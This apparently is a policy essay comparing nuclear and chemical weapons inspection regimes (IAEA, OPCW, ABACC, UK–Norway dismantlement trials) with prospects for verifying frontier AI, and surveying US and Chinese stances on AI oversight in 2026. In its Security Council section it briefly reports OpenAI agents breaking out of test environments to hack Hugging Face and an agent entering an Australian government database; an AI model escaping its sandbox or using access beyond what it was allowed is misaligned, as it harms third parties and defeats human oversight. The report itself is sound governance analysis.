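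But "all other states" includes Germany, Japan, Canada and other close American allies. The developing regions are in a weaker position on their own. At the IAEA, 15 elected seats could go to developing countries, and Latin America, Africa and South Asia have one designated seat each. Those 18 seats are a bare majority of the 35, so all 18 members would have to agree. At the OPCW, Africa, Asia and Latin America together hold 26 seats, including those of China and Japan, which is two short of the number needed to find a violation. That is more than enough to prevent a finding, but too few to stop an inspection.

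They have more power to protect an inspection. Suppose Brazil asked for a visit to an American plant while both countries sat on the Council. Neither could vote, which would leave 39 members, and the United States would need the votes of 31 of them to stop the visit. Africa's nine members could defeat the attempt by abstaining.

### The Iran votes

Regional groups seldom vote together, and their members have repeatedly split over the IAEA's long dispute with Iran. In September 2005 the Board found, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. India, Ghana and Argentina voted in favour with the United States, while Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa abstained and Venezuela voted against. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, which began imposing sanctions that December.

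The sanctions eventually led to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. Wasil and colleagues note that it reimposed sanctions even though Iran at first kept complying, as IAEA reports confirmed. The inspectors' finding of compliance did not bind the great power that had asked for the inspections.

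On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, which would have passed by 19 to 14 even if every abstainer had joined them. Russia and China had tried to protect a partner, and in the Security Council, where they are permanent members, either could have done so with a veto.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Israel had been preparing an attack for a long time, so the vote alone does not explain the war. But the governments that supported the resolution could not control what others did after it passed, and the inspectors lost much of their remaining access.

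In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions on Iran that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted. The deal allowed this because, once a party complained, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China called the step invalid but could not stop it through the Council. The OPCW's challenge inspections work similarly, going ahead unless members vote to stop them. Germany has no permanent seat on the Council, but it had the same right to complain as Britain and France.

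In June 2026 the IAEA Board demanded that Iran readmit inspectors to its nuclear sites and account for its near-weapons-grade uranium, but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). It made the referral in September, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* reports. Tehran blamed the standoff on the United States and Israel and what the state broadcaster called their "wars of aggression" in PressTV's *Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime* (2026). A senior Russian diplomat called the resolution "disgraceful". Russia and China can veto any new measure in the Security Council.

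Under the statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council. In practice it waited more than four months after the 2005 finding and about fifteen months after the 2025 one. Members thus treat reporting as a political choice, which gives undecided governments some say over timing. The Board has few penalties of its own, and none would trouble a country with a large nuclear industry. It can cut off the agency's technical help, ask for equipment back, and recommend that the General Conference suspend a member's privileges.

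### Who has to accept inspectors

No comparable vote on the United States or China has taken place, and the rules make one very unlikely. The IAEA's statute provides for safeguards on projects the agency assists and where the states concerned request them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty went further and required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. It placed no such duty on the five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold vetoes in the UN Security Council.

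The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspection only by voluntary offer. Each government lists civilian facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency may choose to inspect, and it can remove a facility from the list. A country such as Indonesia may therefore sit on the agency's Board of Governors and help judge Iran's compliance, but no treaty rule allows the Board to judge an American or Chinese warhead factory. The non-nuclear states accepted this in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament, and many have complained ever since that the promise has not been kept.

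The Chemical Weapons Convention has no privileged class of members. Each must declare its stocks, destroy them under the eyes of OPCW inspectors, and accept challenge inspections. The two largest possessors, Russia and the United States, finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2017 and 2023, with international inspectors at the destruction plants. This is the best evidence from either body that outsiders can verify something important inside a great power. However, both governments had already decided that they no longer needed the weapons, so verification served a policy they wanted anyway. No leading power yet regards frontier AI as something it no longer needs.

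Equality between states also has limits at the chemical weapons inspectorate. When the US Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so a president who used this power would put the United States in breach, but the inspectors would still be unable to enter.

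No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so the procedure remains untested. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical sites in April 2018, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses why Washington, if it knew so much about the sites, did not send inspectors first. An accuser has several reasons to hold back. It must supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the site has been cleaned up, the inspectors' report will help the guilty party. A small country must also consider what the accused might do to its trade or aid. A right that requires one government to make the accusation in its own name may go unused for a long time, even when the voting rule strongly favours the accuser.

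### Three contests at the OPCW

The OPCW's members have voted several times on matters of great importance to a great power. In April 2002 they voted on a US effort to remove the organisation's head, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat they had unanimously reappointed two years earlier. According to the encyclopaedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the United States accused him of confrontational conduct, mismanagement and pursuing inappropriate roles for the organisation. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war.

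The convention sets out how members appoint a Director-General but has no procedure for dismissing one. The United States still called a special session of the conference, after threatening to withhold its contribution of more than a fifth of the budget. Forty-eight members voted to remove Bustani as Director-General, 7 voted against and 43 abstained.

The conference decides matters of substance by two-thirds of those voting, and abstentions do not count, so 48 governments, about a third of the membership, could dismiss Bustani. If 18 of the 43 abstainers had voted no, he would have kept his job. The developing countries had enough votes to save him, but too many of their governments decided that he was not worth a quarrel with the United States. The administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization later ruled that the dismissal was improper and awarded him €50,000 in damages,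 but by then the organisation had a new head.

Sixteen years later the conference's voting rule worked against Russia. In 2017 Moscow had used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN and OPCW team that named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. OPCW inspectors could still establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but they could not say who had used it. Britain took the matter to a special session of the conference, which in June 2018 voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation attribute attacks itself. The proposal needed 71 of the 106 votes cast. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia and its allies tried to curb the new power that November and lost by 82 to 30.

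As a result of the change, investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in 2017. That July, according to HSToday, the Executive Council adopted a decision that said Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons and listed what it had to put right. The decision needed 28 votes and passed by 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's voting rights.

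The British proposal avoided a veto by moving the question to another forum, as Australia had done to save the test-ban treaty in 1996. The United States supported both efforts.

Russia then lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time in November 2023, when members voted on three of the five Eastern European seats and gave one to Ukraine (FDD, 2024). The convention reserves no seat for a named country, but one Eastern European seat should "as a rule" go to the country with the region's most significant chemical industry. That description would seem to fit Russia, but members still voted it off. At the IAEA, by contrast, the Board still designated Russia as one of the most technologically advanced members, so a Russian governor could vote on Iran in 2025.

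The loss embarrassed Russia and deprived it of a vote, a place in private negotiations and one of the abstentions that can block a decision. It changed little else. Russia remains a member because the convention does not allow members to be expelled, and the loss did not require it to admit any inspectors. FDD, which accuses Russia of using chemical weapons, complained that other members had still imposed no consequences.

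The United States has never faced a defeat of this kind at either body. Russia was isolated after its invasion of Ukraine, and its contribution was easier to replace. To pass a motion against Washington, many governments would have to vote against their main ally, their largest export market or the organisation's biggest funder, and the abstentions of 2002 suggest that most of them would abstain. Governments would probably be similarly cautious about opposing China, a leading trading partner for much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

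For an AI agency, the question of who must accept inspection therefore comes before the number of seats. If its founders copied the nuclear rules, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia could hold a comfortable majority on the board and still be able to inspect only one another's data centres, not those in the United States and China. Under the chemical rules, any of the three could demand an inspection in the United States, which would have twelve hours to find the votes to stop it. The United States and China would also consider that difference when deciding which treaty to sign.

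## Brazil–Argentina inspections and the UK–Norway warhead experiments

Inspections might still be useful even if most members of an AI agency could inspect only one another. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear facilities since the early 1990s. In the 1980s both countries enriched uranium in plants that the IAEA could not enter, and each had reason to wonder whether the other was working towards a bomb. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought unfair because it let five states keep nuclear weapons.

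### Neighbours as inspectors

The presidents of Brazil and Argentina began by touring each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, the governments set up a common system of accounting for nuclear material in November 1990 and started reciprocal inspections. In July 1991 they promised not to make, acquire or test any nuclear explosive, and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the inspections.

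Each government tells ABACC what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from each country then check the other's plants. Most of them work for nuclear bodies at home and join ABACC only for a mission, so they may well know from their ordinary jobs where material could go missing. The agency's governing commission has two members from each country, so neither can outvote the other. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend it or leave.

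ABACC carried out 119 inspections in 2025. It has 98 inspectors and is responsible for 75 facilities. Marzo (2025) puts the total since the agency began at more than 3,500 inspections, about a tenth of them unannounced. On an average day, three or four inspectors are on a mission. The agency also trains its own inspectors, and its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists a general course for Brazilian inspectors and one on seals and cameras for Argentine inspectors.

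In December 1991, Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement that covers all the nuclear material in both countries. It took effect in March 1994. ABACC collects the two governments' accounts of this material and passes them to the IAEA. The IAEA can draw on ABACC's findings, but it makes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusion, so other countries don't have to take Brazil and Argentina's word for the results. Under the agreement, the two agencies are to avoid needless duplication, so they usually inspect together. This takes a lot of coordination. ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) records 29 meetings in 2023 with the IAEA and national authorities, and seven more with national authorities alone.

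If the IAEA could not confirm that all the material was accounted for, it could report the two countries, as it later reported Iran, so they could not settle such a problem privately.

### The hidden centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The plant uses gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter form of uranium from the heavier one. Engineers link them in groups called cascades, which can make reactor fuel or, if connected and run differently, material for a bomb. An inspector therefore needs to know how much uranium enters and leaves, and how the pipes connect. The exact design of the spinning parts matters more to someone who wants to build a centrifuge.

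When IAEA inspectors came in April, Brazil would not let them see many of the centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. Brazil argued that its design was new and that competitors might copy it. The IAEA wanted a better view to make sure that nobody was diverting material to a weapons programme.

Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, used the same argument about secrets to put off signing the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA broader inspection rights. Marra (2004), in *Amorim*, reported that he did so at a joint press conference with US Secretary of State Colin Powell, who said Washington was not worried about Brazil's programme. Iran could not have expected the same reassurance that year.

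On 19 October the inspectors reportedly saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not some other parts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). A technical team returned in mid-November to verify the plant's design. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* explains that the compromise that followed let Brazil cover the bearings in the first module, which had four cascades, but required it to redesign the casings for later modules.

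Each side thus got much of what it needed, but a cover that protects a trade secret can also hide something else. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* raises the suspicion that Brazil was hiding where the centrifuges came from. In 1996 Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge firm, whom Germany wanted to prosecute for selling blueprints to Iraq. The Wisconsin Project cites evidence that he and others had also helped Brazil, though this does not establish that the Resende machines were copies. An AI company might likewise ask inspectors to stay away from a row of servers, saying it needed to protect its methods, when it was actually hiding smuggled chips.

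### Authority or shelter

Before 1991, the IAEA could inspect only particular plants in Brazil and Argentina. The four-party agreement that year opened all their other declared plants to the agency, so the arrangement did not let the two countries escape outside checks.

Twenty years later it did help them avoid stricter ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most trade in nuclear technology, was tightening its conditions for selling enrichment equipment. In June 2011, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, the group accepted the four-party agreement as politically equivalent to an Additional Protocol, though the two differ technically. The Additional Protocol lets inspectors ask for access well beyond declared plants, which they would need to find a secret one, while a four-party inspection mostly checks declared material. The United Kingdom argued in a 2025 draft report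 on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the universal standard should be full safeguards plus the protocol.

Brazil and Argentina have real authority over each other. They wrote their own rules, they can enter each other's plants, and no great power can cancel the arrangement, which has outlasted many changes of government in both countries. But it gives them no say over any other country's programme, and two neighbours on good terms may come to share an interest in lax inspections. The IAEA's independent measurements are the main protection against that. Argentina's right to inspect the Resende plant also did not settle what inspectors could see there, which Brazil and the IAEA negotiated.

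### Watching a warhead come apart

Norway has no nuclear weapons, so it could not offer British inspectors reciprocal access. In 2007 it became the first state without such weapons to work with a nuclear-armed one on how to verify that a warhead has been dismantled. Britain had offered to cooperate with interested governments two years earlier. VERTIC observed the work, and four Norwegian laboratories took part, including NORSAR, the seismic institute that had helped prepare the nuclear test ban.

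The difficulty is partly legal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others build a bomb, and forbids the others from accepting such help, so a Norwegian inspector who closely examined the inside of a British warhead could put both countries in breach. But an inspector who sees only a closed box cannot tell whether it holds a warhead.

One answer is managed access, which means letting inspectors into a secret site under agreed restrictions. The United Kingdom and Norway tried this in Norway in December 2008 and June 2009, using an imaginary treaty between "Torland", which had ten old bombs to dismantle, and "Luvania", which had none and would watch one being dismantled. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) explains that the two countries swapped roles to avoid leaking real secrets, so Norway played the nuclear power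 and Britain played the inspector. A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

The hosts checked the inspectors' identities, took their phones and watches, and searched them with a metal detector. Guards escorted them past covered equipment and areas marked off-limits. The inspectors wrote on the hosts' numbered notepads, and the hosts read the notes before the inspectors left. Host staff operated the instruments while the inspectors watched.

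Within those limits, the inspectors tried to keep track of the bomb's core from the first container to the last. Before the work started, they swept the rooms for radiation to check that nobody had hidden a second source, then sealed possible ways out. Each seal carried a dab of glitter glue. Nobody can reproduce the glitter's random pattern, so the inspectors could compare photographs to tell whether someone had replaced a seal. After the work, they swept the rooms again. They also checked for radiation in every container that left the site and was not supposed to hold part of the bomb.

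### A box with two lights

To check the sealed container that did hold the core, the inspectors used an information barrier. The two countries had designed it together, and each built a prototype. It works like this:

1. A detector beside the sealed container records the energies of the gamma rays coming out. Each radioactive material gives off its own pattern, so the full recording could reveal secrets about the weapon.
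2. An electronic unit compares the recording with a test that both sides have agreed in advance.
3. The unit shows a green light if the declared material is there, and a red one if it is absent or there is too little of it.
4. The unit immediately deletes the recording. The inspectors see only the light.

The cobalt was easy to recognise. A later version of the device tested real plutonium by comparing the amounts of two forms, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. Weapons-grade plutonium contains a high proportion of plutonium-239. A government may want to keep the exact ratio in its warheads secret, so the device reports only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold. The team tried it on plutonium samples at Dounreay, in Scotland, in 2012, and used the results to make it more accurate.

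A green light means little unless both sides trust the box. The host worries that it might store or transmit the recording, while the inspector worries that it might show green regardless of what is in the container. Each would therefore have had good reason to refuse a box that the other had built alone.

Joint design eased both worries. The engineers used standard commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module for a spare, and could take the modules away to look for tampering. After the measurement the inspector could examine everything except the module that had processed the data. The team also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in code much closer to what the processor runs, to learn which was easier to check.

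Norway could take part without knowing anything about a British warhead. The engineers only had to agree on the question, the threshold and how the box worked.

### What went wrong

In June 2009 the box gave the correct answer all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the object had stayed under watch throughout, but they could not confirm that it had ever been a warhead. A host could put some suitable plutonium in a container, get a green light from the box and keep the real warhead somewhere else. The project called this the "initialization problem" and did not solve it. Paperwork on the weapon's history helped a little, but it came from the host.

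The exercise also had smaller practical problems. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. The hosts covered some tools they needed during the dismantling, and because nobody could seal these tools, the covers might have hidden material. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts' staff and could take measurements unsupervised. The hosts also supplied nearly all the equipment, and the participants only simulated the checks on whether it could be trusted.

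The next exercise, in December 2010, went worse for the inspectors. Norway played the inspector at a real British site, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, in an area not used for dismantling warheads. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) says the hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. They gave the Norwegians no building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. Fire and explosives rules reduced the time for looking around. The Norwegians left without a clear picture of what the building was for and could not work out how to inspect it properly.

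A comparison of the two exercises suggests that the host's attitude mattered at least as much as the technology. The British inspectors in 2009 called Torland's cooperation "exemplary". But inspectors who get on well with their hosts may mistake trust for confidence. Researchers at King's College London, who studied later exercises with students, distinguished between the two: trust is a belief about the other side's intentions, while confidence rests on evidence. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that detailed procedures, agreed before anyone arrives, are the only protection against a host that changes its behaviour.

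### From two countries to four

Sweden and the United States joined the work in 2015, and the group became the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. In October 2017 it held the LETTERPRESS exercise at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons base, with inspectors from several countries working as one team. A later exercise brought about 40 people to a disused facility at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. DSA (2024), the Norwegian radiation authority, says this exercise added continuous monitoring to check that a state is not secretly making or maintaining weapons between visits.

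All these were rehearsals, and by 2015 the information barrier was still a research tool. Its designers warned that it would be difficult to use in a working weapons facility. Plant (2019) points out in *The Disarmament Laboratory* that Britain had made its own warhead cuts without any verification and belonged to no nuclear arms control agreement except the test ban. The research also helped the government at home. In March 2007 more than a quarter of the governing Labour Party's MPs voted against keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, and verification work let ministers show that they took disarmament seriously. Plant thinks this was a significant part of the motive, though not all of it. Britain has since raised its warhead limit to 260.

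Norway's authority was therefore narrow. It helped decide what the box would measure and how, a real power that most states lack, but it gained no right to take the box anywhere.

### What would carry over to AI

Mutual inspection depends on both sides having similar facilities to show. Brazil lets Argentine inspectors into Resende because Brazilians can visit Argentina's plants. A country with one modest data centre cannot offer the United States the same bargain, because US officials would learn almost nothing from visiting it.

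Countries with large stocks of imported chips could still use the method among themselves. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, or Japan and South Korea, could count the chips in each other's data centres. This would make smuggling harder and train inspectors who understand the equipment. The countries would first have to make sure they had the right to enter the sites, since foreign companies run many of them. The inspections would not cover frontier training in the United States and China.

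The closest match in AI to Argentina and Brazil is the United States and China, two rivals with similar programmes and little trust in each other. If they set up a joint inspectorate, other governments should expect them, given the 2011 precedent, to offer it as a substitute for outside inspection. The remedy would be to add an outside inspector like the IAEA, with the right to take independent measurements. But Argentina and Brazil had a reason to admit the IAEA, because suppliers were increasingly unwilling to sell nuclear technology to countries without full safeguards. Few governments have similar leverage over the United States or China.

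Joint design looks more promising for a middle power because it requires good engineers but not a frontier model. An AI version of the box might monitor a data centre's activity and show a green light if no training run had exceeded an agreed size. Researchers are already working on ways to check computations without exposing them. A country such as Norway could help build the device and test it on small public models, just as the UK–Norway experiments used cobalt in place of plutonium. It could also use its own data centre to play the part of a company protecting its secrets.

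The engineering would be much harder, however. Plutonium gives off the same gamma rays whoever owns it, but a company can edit its own logs, so a reliable device would have to take its readings from the chips or the cables between them. A leading AI chip has far too many transistors for an inspector to check it the way the Norwegians could check a board of standard parts. The initialization problem would also return, because a green light would show only that the training run the company presented had kept to the limit. The company might have done another run elsewhere. Time is also short. After eight years, the British and Norwegian engineers still had only a research tool, and most AI chips are obsolete within that time.

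Some of the work would not need such a device. Carlson (2019) points out that several tasks in verifying nuclear disarmament involve no sensitive information. Similarly, inspectors from almost any country could count racks in a data centre, seal unused machines or read the electricity meter without learning how to train a model.

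## How the United States and China treat outside oversight of AI

A device like the one Norway and Britain designed could check compliance with an AI agreement only if it were installed inside American and Chinese data centres, and neither government has shown any willingness to allow that. The United States rejects international oversight of AI outright. China supports a global framework under the United Nations, but the AI organisation it founded in 2026 has no announced role in verification.

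### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting and argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. No treaty gives Australia the right to inspect OpenAI.

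Four people from outside government briefed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what they asked for, and the table compares their requests with the positions of the United States and China.

| Speaker | Main request or position |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them |
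| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reports |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Systems that let states assess frontier models and verify commitments; narrow bans, such as on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did |
| Michael Kratsios, United States | Dialogue that does not turn into global governance |
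| Fu Cong, China | The UN as the main channel; more say for developing countries |

Of the four briefers, only Amodei, the head of an American company, specifically proposed verification. He asked that states be able to check companies like his own. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned at the same meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Even Amodei's proposal would do little for Kenya or Brazil if only the richest states could run the evaluations.

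The Council could not have settled the matter anyway, since the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

### Why the United States refuses

Kratsios had used stronger words before. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. The day before the Council met in 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme". His reason was that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger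 than the industrial revolution", according to Roytburg (2026), *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

The administration set out a fuller case in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, picks out three complaints in the plan about international efforts: they tend to favour "burdensome regulations", they promote cultural agendas at odds with American values, and the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them.

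The complaint about burdens is partly justified. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so a cap on training runs would fall mostly on American companies. Dozens of other governments could vote for the cap while giving up almost nothing themselves. They might answer that they also bear the risks of AI without earning the profits, but an American negotiator would still be right to notice that the burden is uneven.

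The worry about Chinese influence is also reasonable. Many governments depend on trade with China and might abstain if an inspectorate accused it of cheating. American violations would also probably be easier to detect than Chinese ones, because the United States has a free press, courts that can make companies hand over documents, and employees who talk to journalists. Inspectors with their own instruments would narrow that gap. Washington could therefore use the same facts to argue for strong verification, as it did with the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War.

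The complaint about cultural agendas has little to do with counting chips, though it might apply to rules on what a chatbot may say.

The US government wants substantial control over AI but opposes sharing that power with other governments. Besides restricting foreigners' access to some American models, it has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and held up the release of one of the company's models, according to Roytburg. In September Trump claimed "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) understates how much control the US government wants when it describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces.

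The United States consults its allies a little more than it does other countries. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also described conversations with allies about coordinating their responses to certain security threats. Allies may learn a good deal from such conversations, but they cannot insist on having them or choose the subject.

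The administration plans to sell American technology to everyone else. CSIS describes a July 2025 executive order that aims for other countries to adopt American standards and governance models along with the technology. A country that buys the whole package will probably also measure its AI systems the way its supplier does, without having negotiated who designs the measurements.

### The White House Accord

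On 29 September, six days after the Council met, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

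None of these steps gives a foreign government any power. No other country helps set the standards, receives the auditors' findings or can ask an auditor to look at a particular model. Foreign officials will learn only what the companies publish and what the US government chooses to pass on. Their countries may still benefit, since a bug that an auditor finds in California can be fixed before it causes trouble in Jakarta.

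Audits can still be useful when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Companies also pay the accountants who check their books, and investors in many countries rely on the results. But the law sets the accounting standards, listed companies must publish their audited accounts, and an accountant who signs false ones can be taken to court. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the findings can presumably leave.

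Audits could become useful abroad if the reports exist and a foreign regulator has a reason to demand them. Brazil, for example, could ask an American company for its auditor's report before a Brazilian government department bought the company's model. Brazil would be relying on its purchasing power, and the company could decide the sale was not worth the disclosure.

### China's case for the United Nations

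Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology at the Security Council meeting. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports his argument that forcing countries to take sides slows progress everywhere, harms small and medium-sized states in particular, and splits technical standards so that systems no longer work together. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He wanted more representation and a stronger voice for developing countries, and a global framework with broad agreement.

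China has obvious selfish reasons to take this position. American export controls restrict its access to the best chips, and a club of American allies could write rules that keep it behind. It also has far more support in the General Assembly than in the G7. But a proposal made for selfish reasons can still be fair, and most developing countries have had little say in AI governance so far.

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework. This stated position is considerably more open than that of the United States, but it is hard to tell how much oversight China would accept in practice. In Xinhua's report of the speech, Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but did not mention inspections or outside tests of Chinese models. Neither country backed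 the call for binding safety measures that more than 20 mostly European leaders made that month.

Beijing also risks little by supporting UN oversight as long as Washington is certain to block it. The test-ban talks are a better guide to how China behaves when inspections become a real prospect. China accepted inspections in those talks but held out for a voting rule that made them harder to start.

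China already gives other countries more access in one respect, because its leading developers publish the weights (the files needed to run a model) for many of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and test it without asking permission, and nobody can take the copy back. Fu encouraged this openness in his speech. But it does not help with models whose weights are unpublished, and a downloaded model does not show how much compute its developer used or what the developer is training now.

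### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries joined at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The United States did not join, and none of the named signatories belongs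 to the European Union.

The membership extends beyond opponents of the United States. Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam all do a lot of business with the United States and would gain little from permanently choosing one side.

Public descriptions of the agreement give little detail about how the organisation will work. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the agreement as creating an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The summary does not describe the body's governing organs, voting rules or funding, and it mentions no verification powers.

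RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the new organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Work on standards could give members some influence over how the world measures AI, which is part of verification authority. The other functions concern spreading the technology.

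On 6 November, China's legislature approved the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members. He added that China was still working to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

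UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed WAICO's founding in Shanghai, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). WAICO does offer seats to countries that have had very few, but nobody has announced that members could ask a Chinese company for its training records.

That could change, since international bodies can acquire new powers. More than twenty years after the OPCW opened, its members authorised it to name those responsible for chemical attacks, over Russian objections. WAICO's members would find it much harder to overrule China, which founded the organisation and hosts its headquarters in Shanghai. American companies would also be very unlikely to admit WAICO inspectors, so an inspectorate would at best cover one of the two leading powers.

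### Inspectors and spies

Both governments are concerned about secrecy, and international inspections have been used for spying before. During the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, as American newspapers revealed in 1999. Many of those inspectors were on loan from their governments. The UN replaced the inspectorate with a new one whose staff worked for the UN itself.

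The United States has been just as wary of outside inspectors. In 1987, while negotiating a ban on medium-range missiles with the Soviet Union, it demanded the right to inspect any suspected site at short notice. When the Soviet Union accepted, the United States withdrew the demand, partly because American agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their own facilities.

Each side has something particular to hide from inspectors. American companies have the most valuable models to protect, while China would want to conceal its chips. If China relies on smuggled chips as heavily as Epoch AI estimates, inspectors who counted them would also be documenting breaches of American export controls, and the serial numbers could lead investigators to the smugglers. China would probably want some form of amnesty before it allowed a count, and an American government would struggle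 to win domestic support for that.

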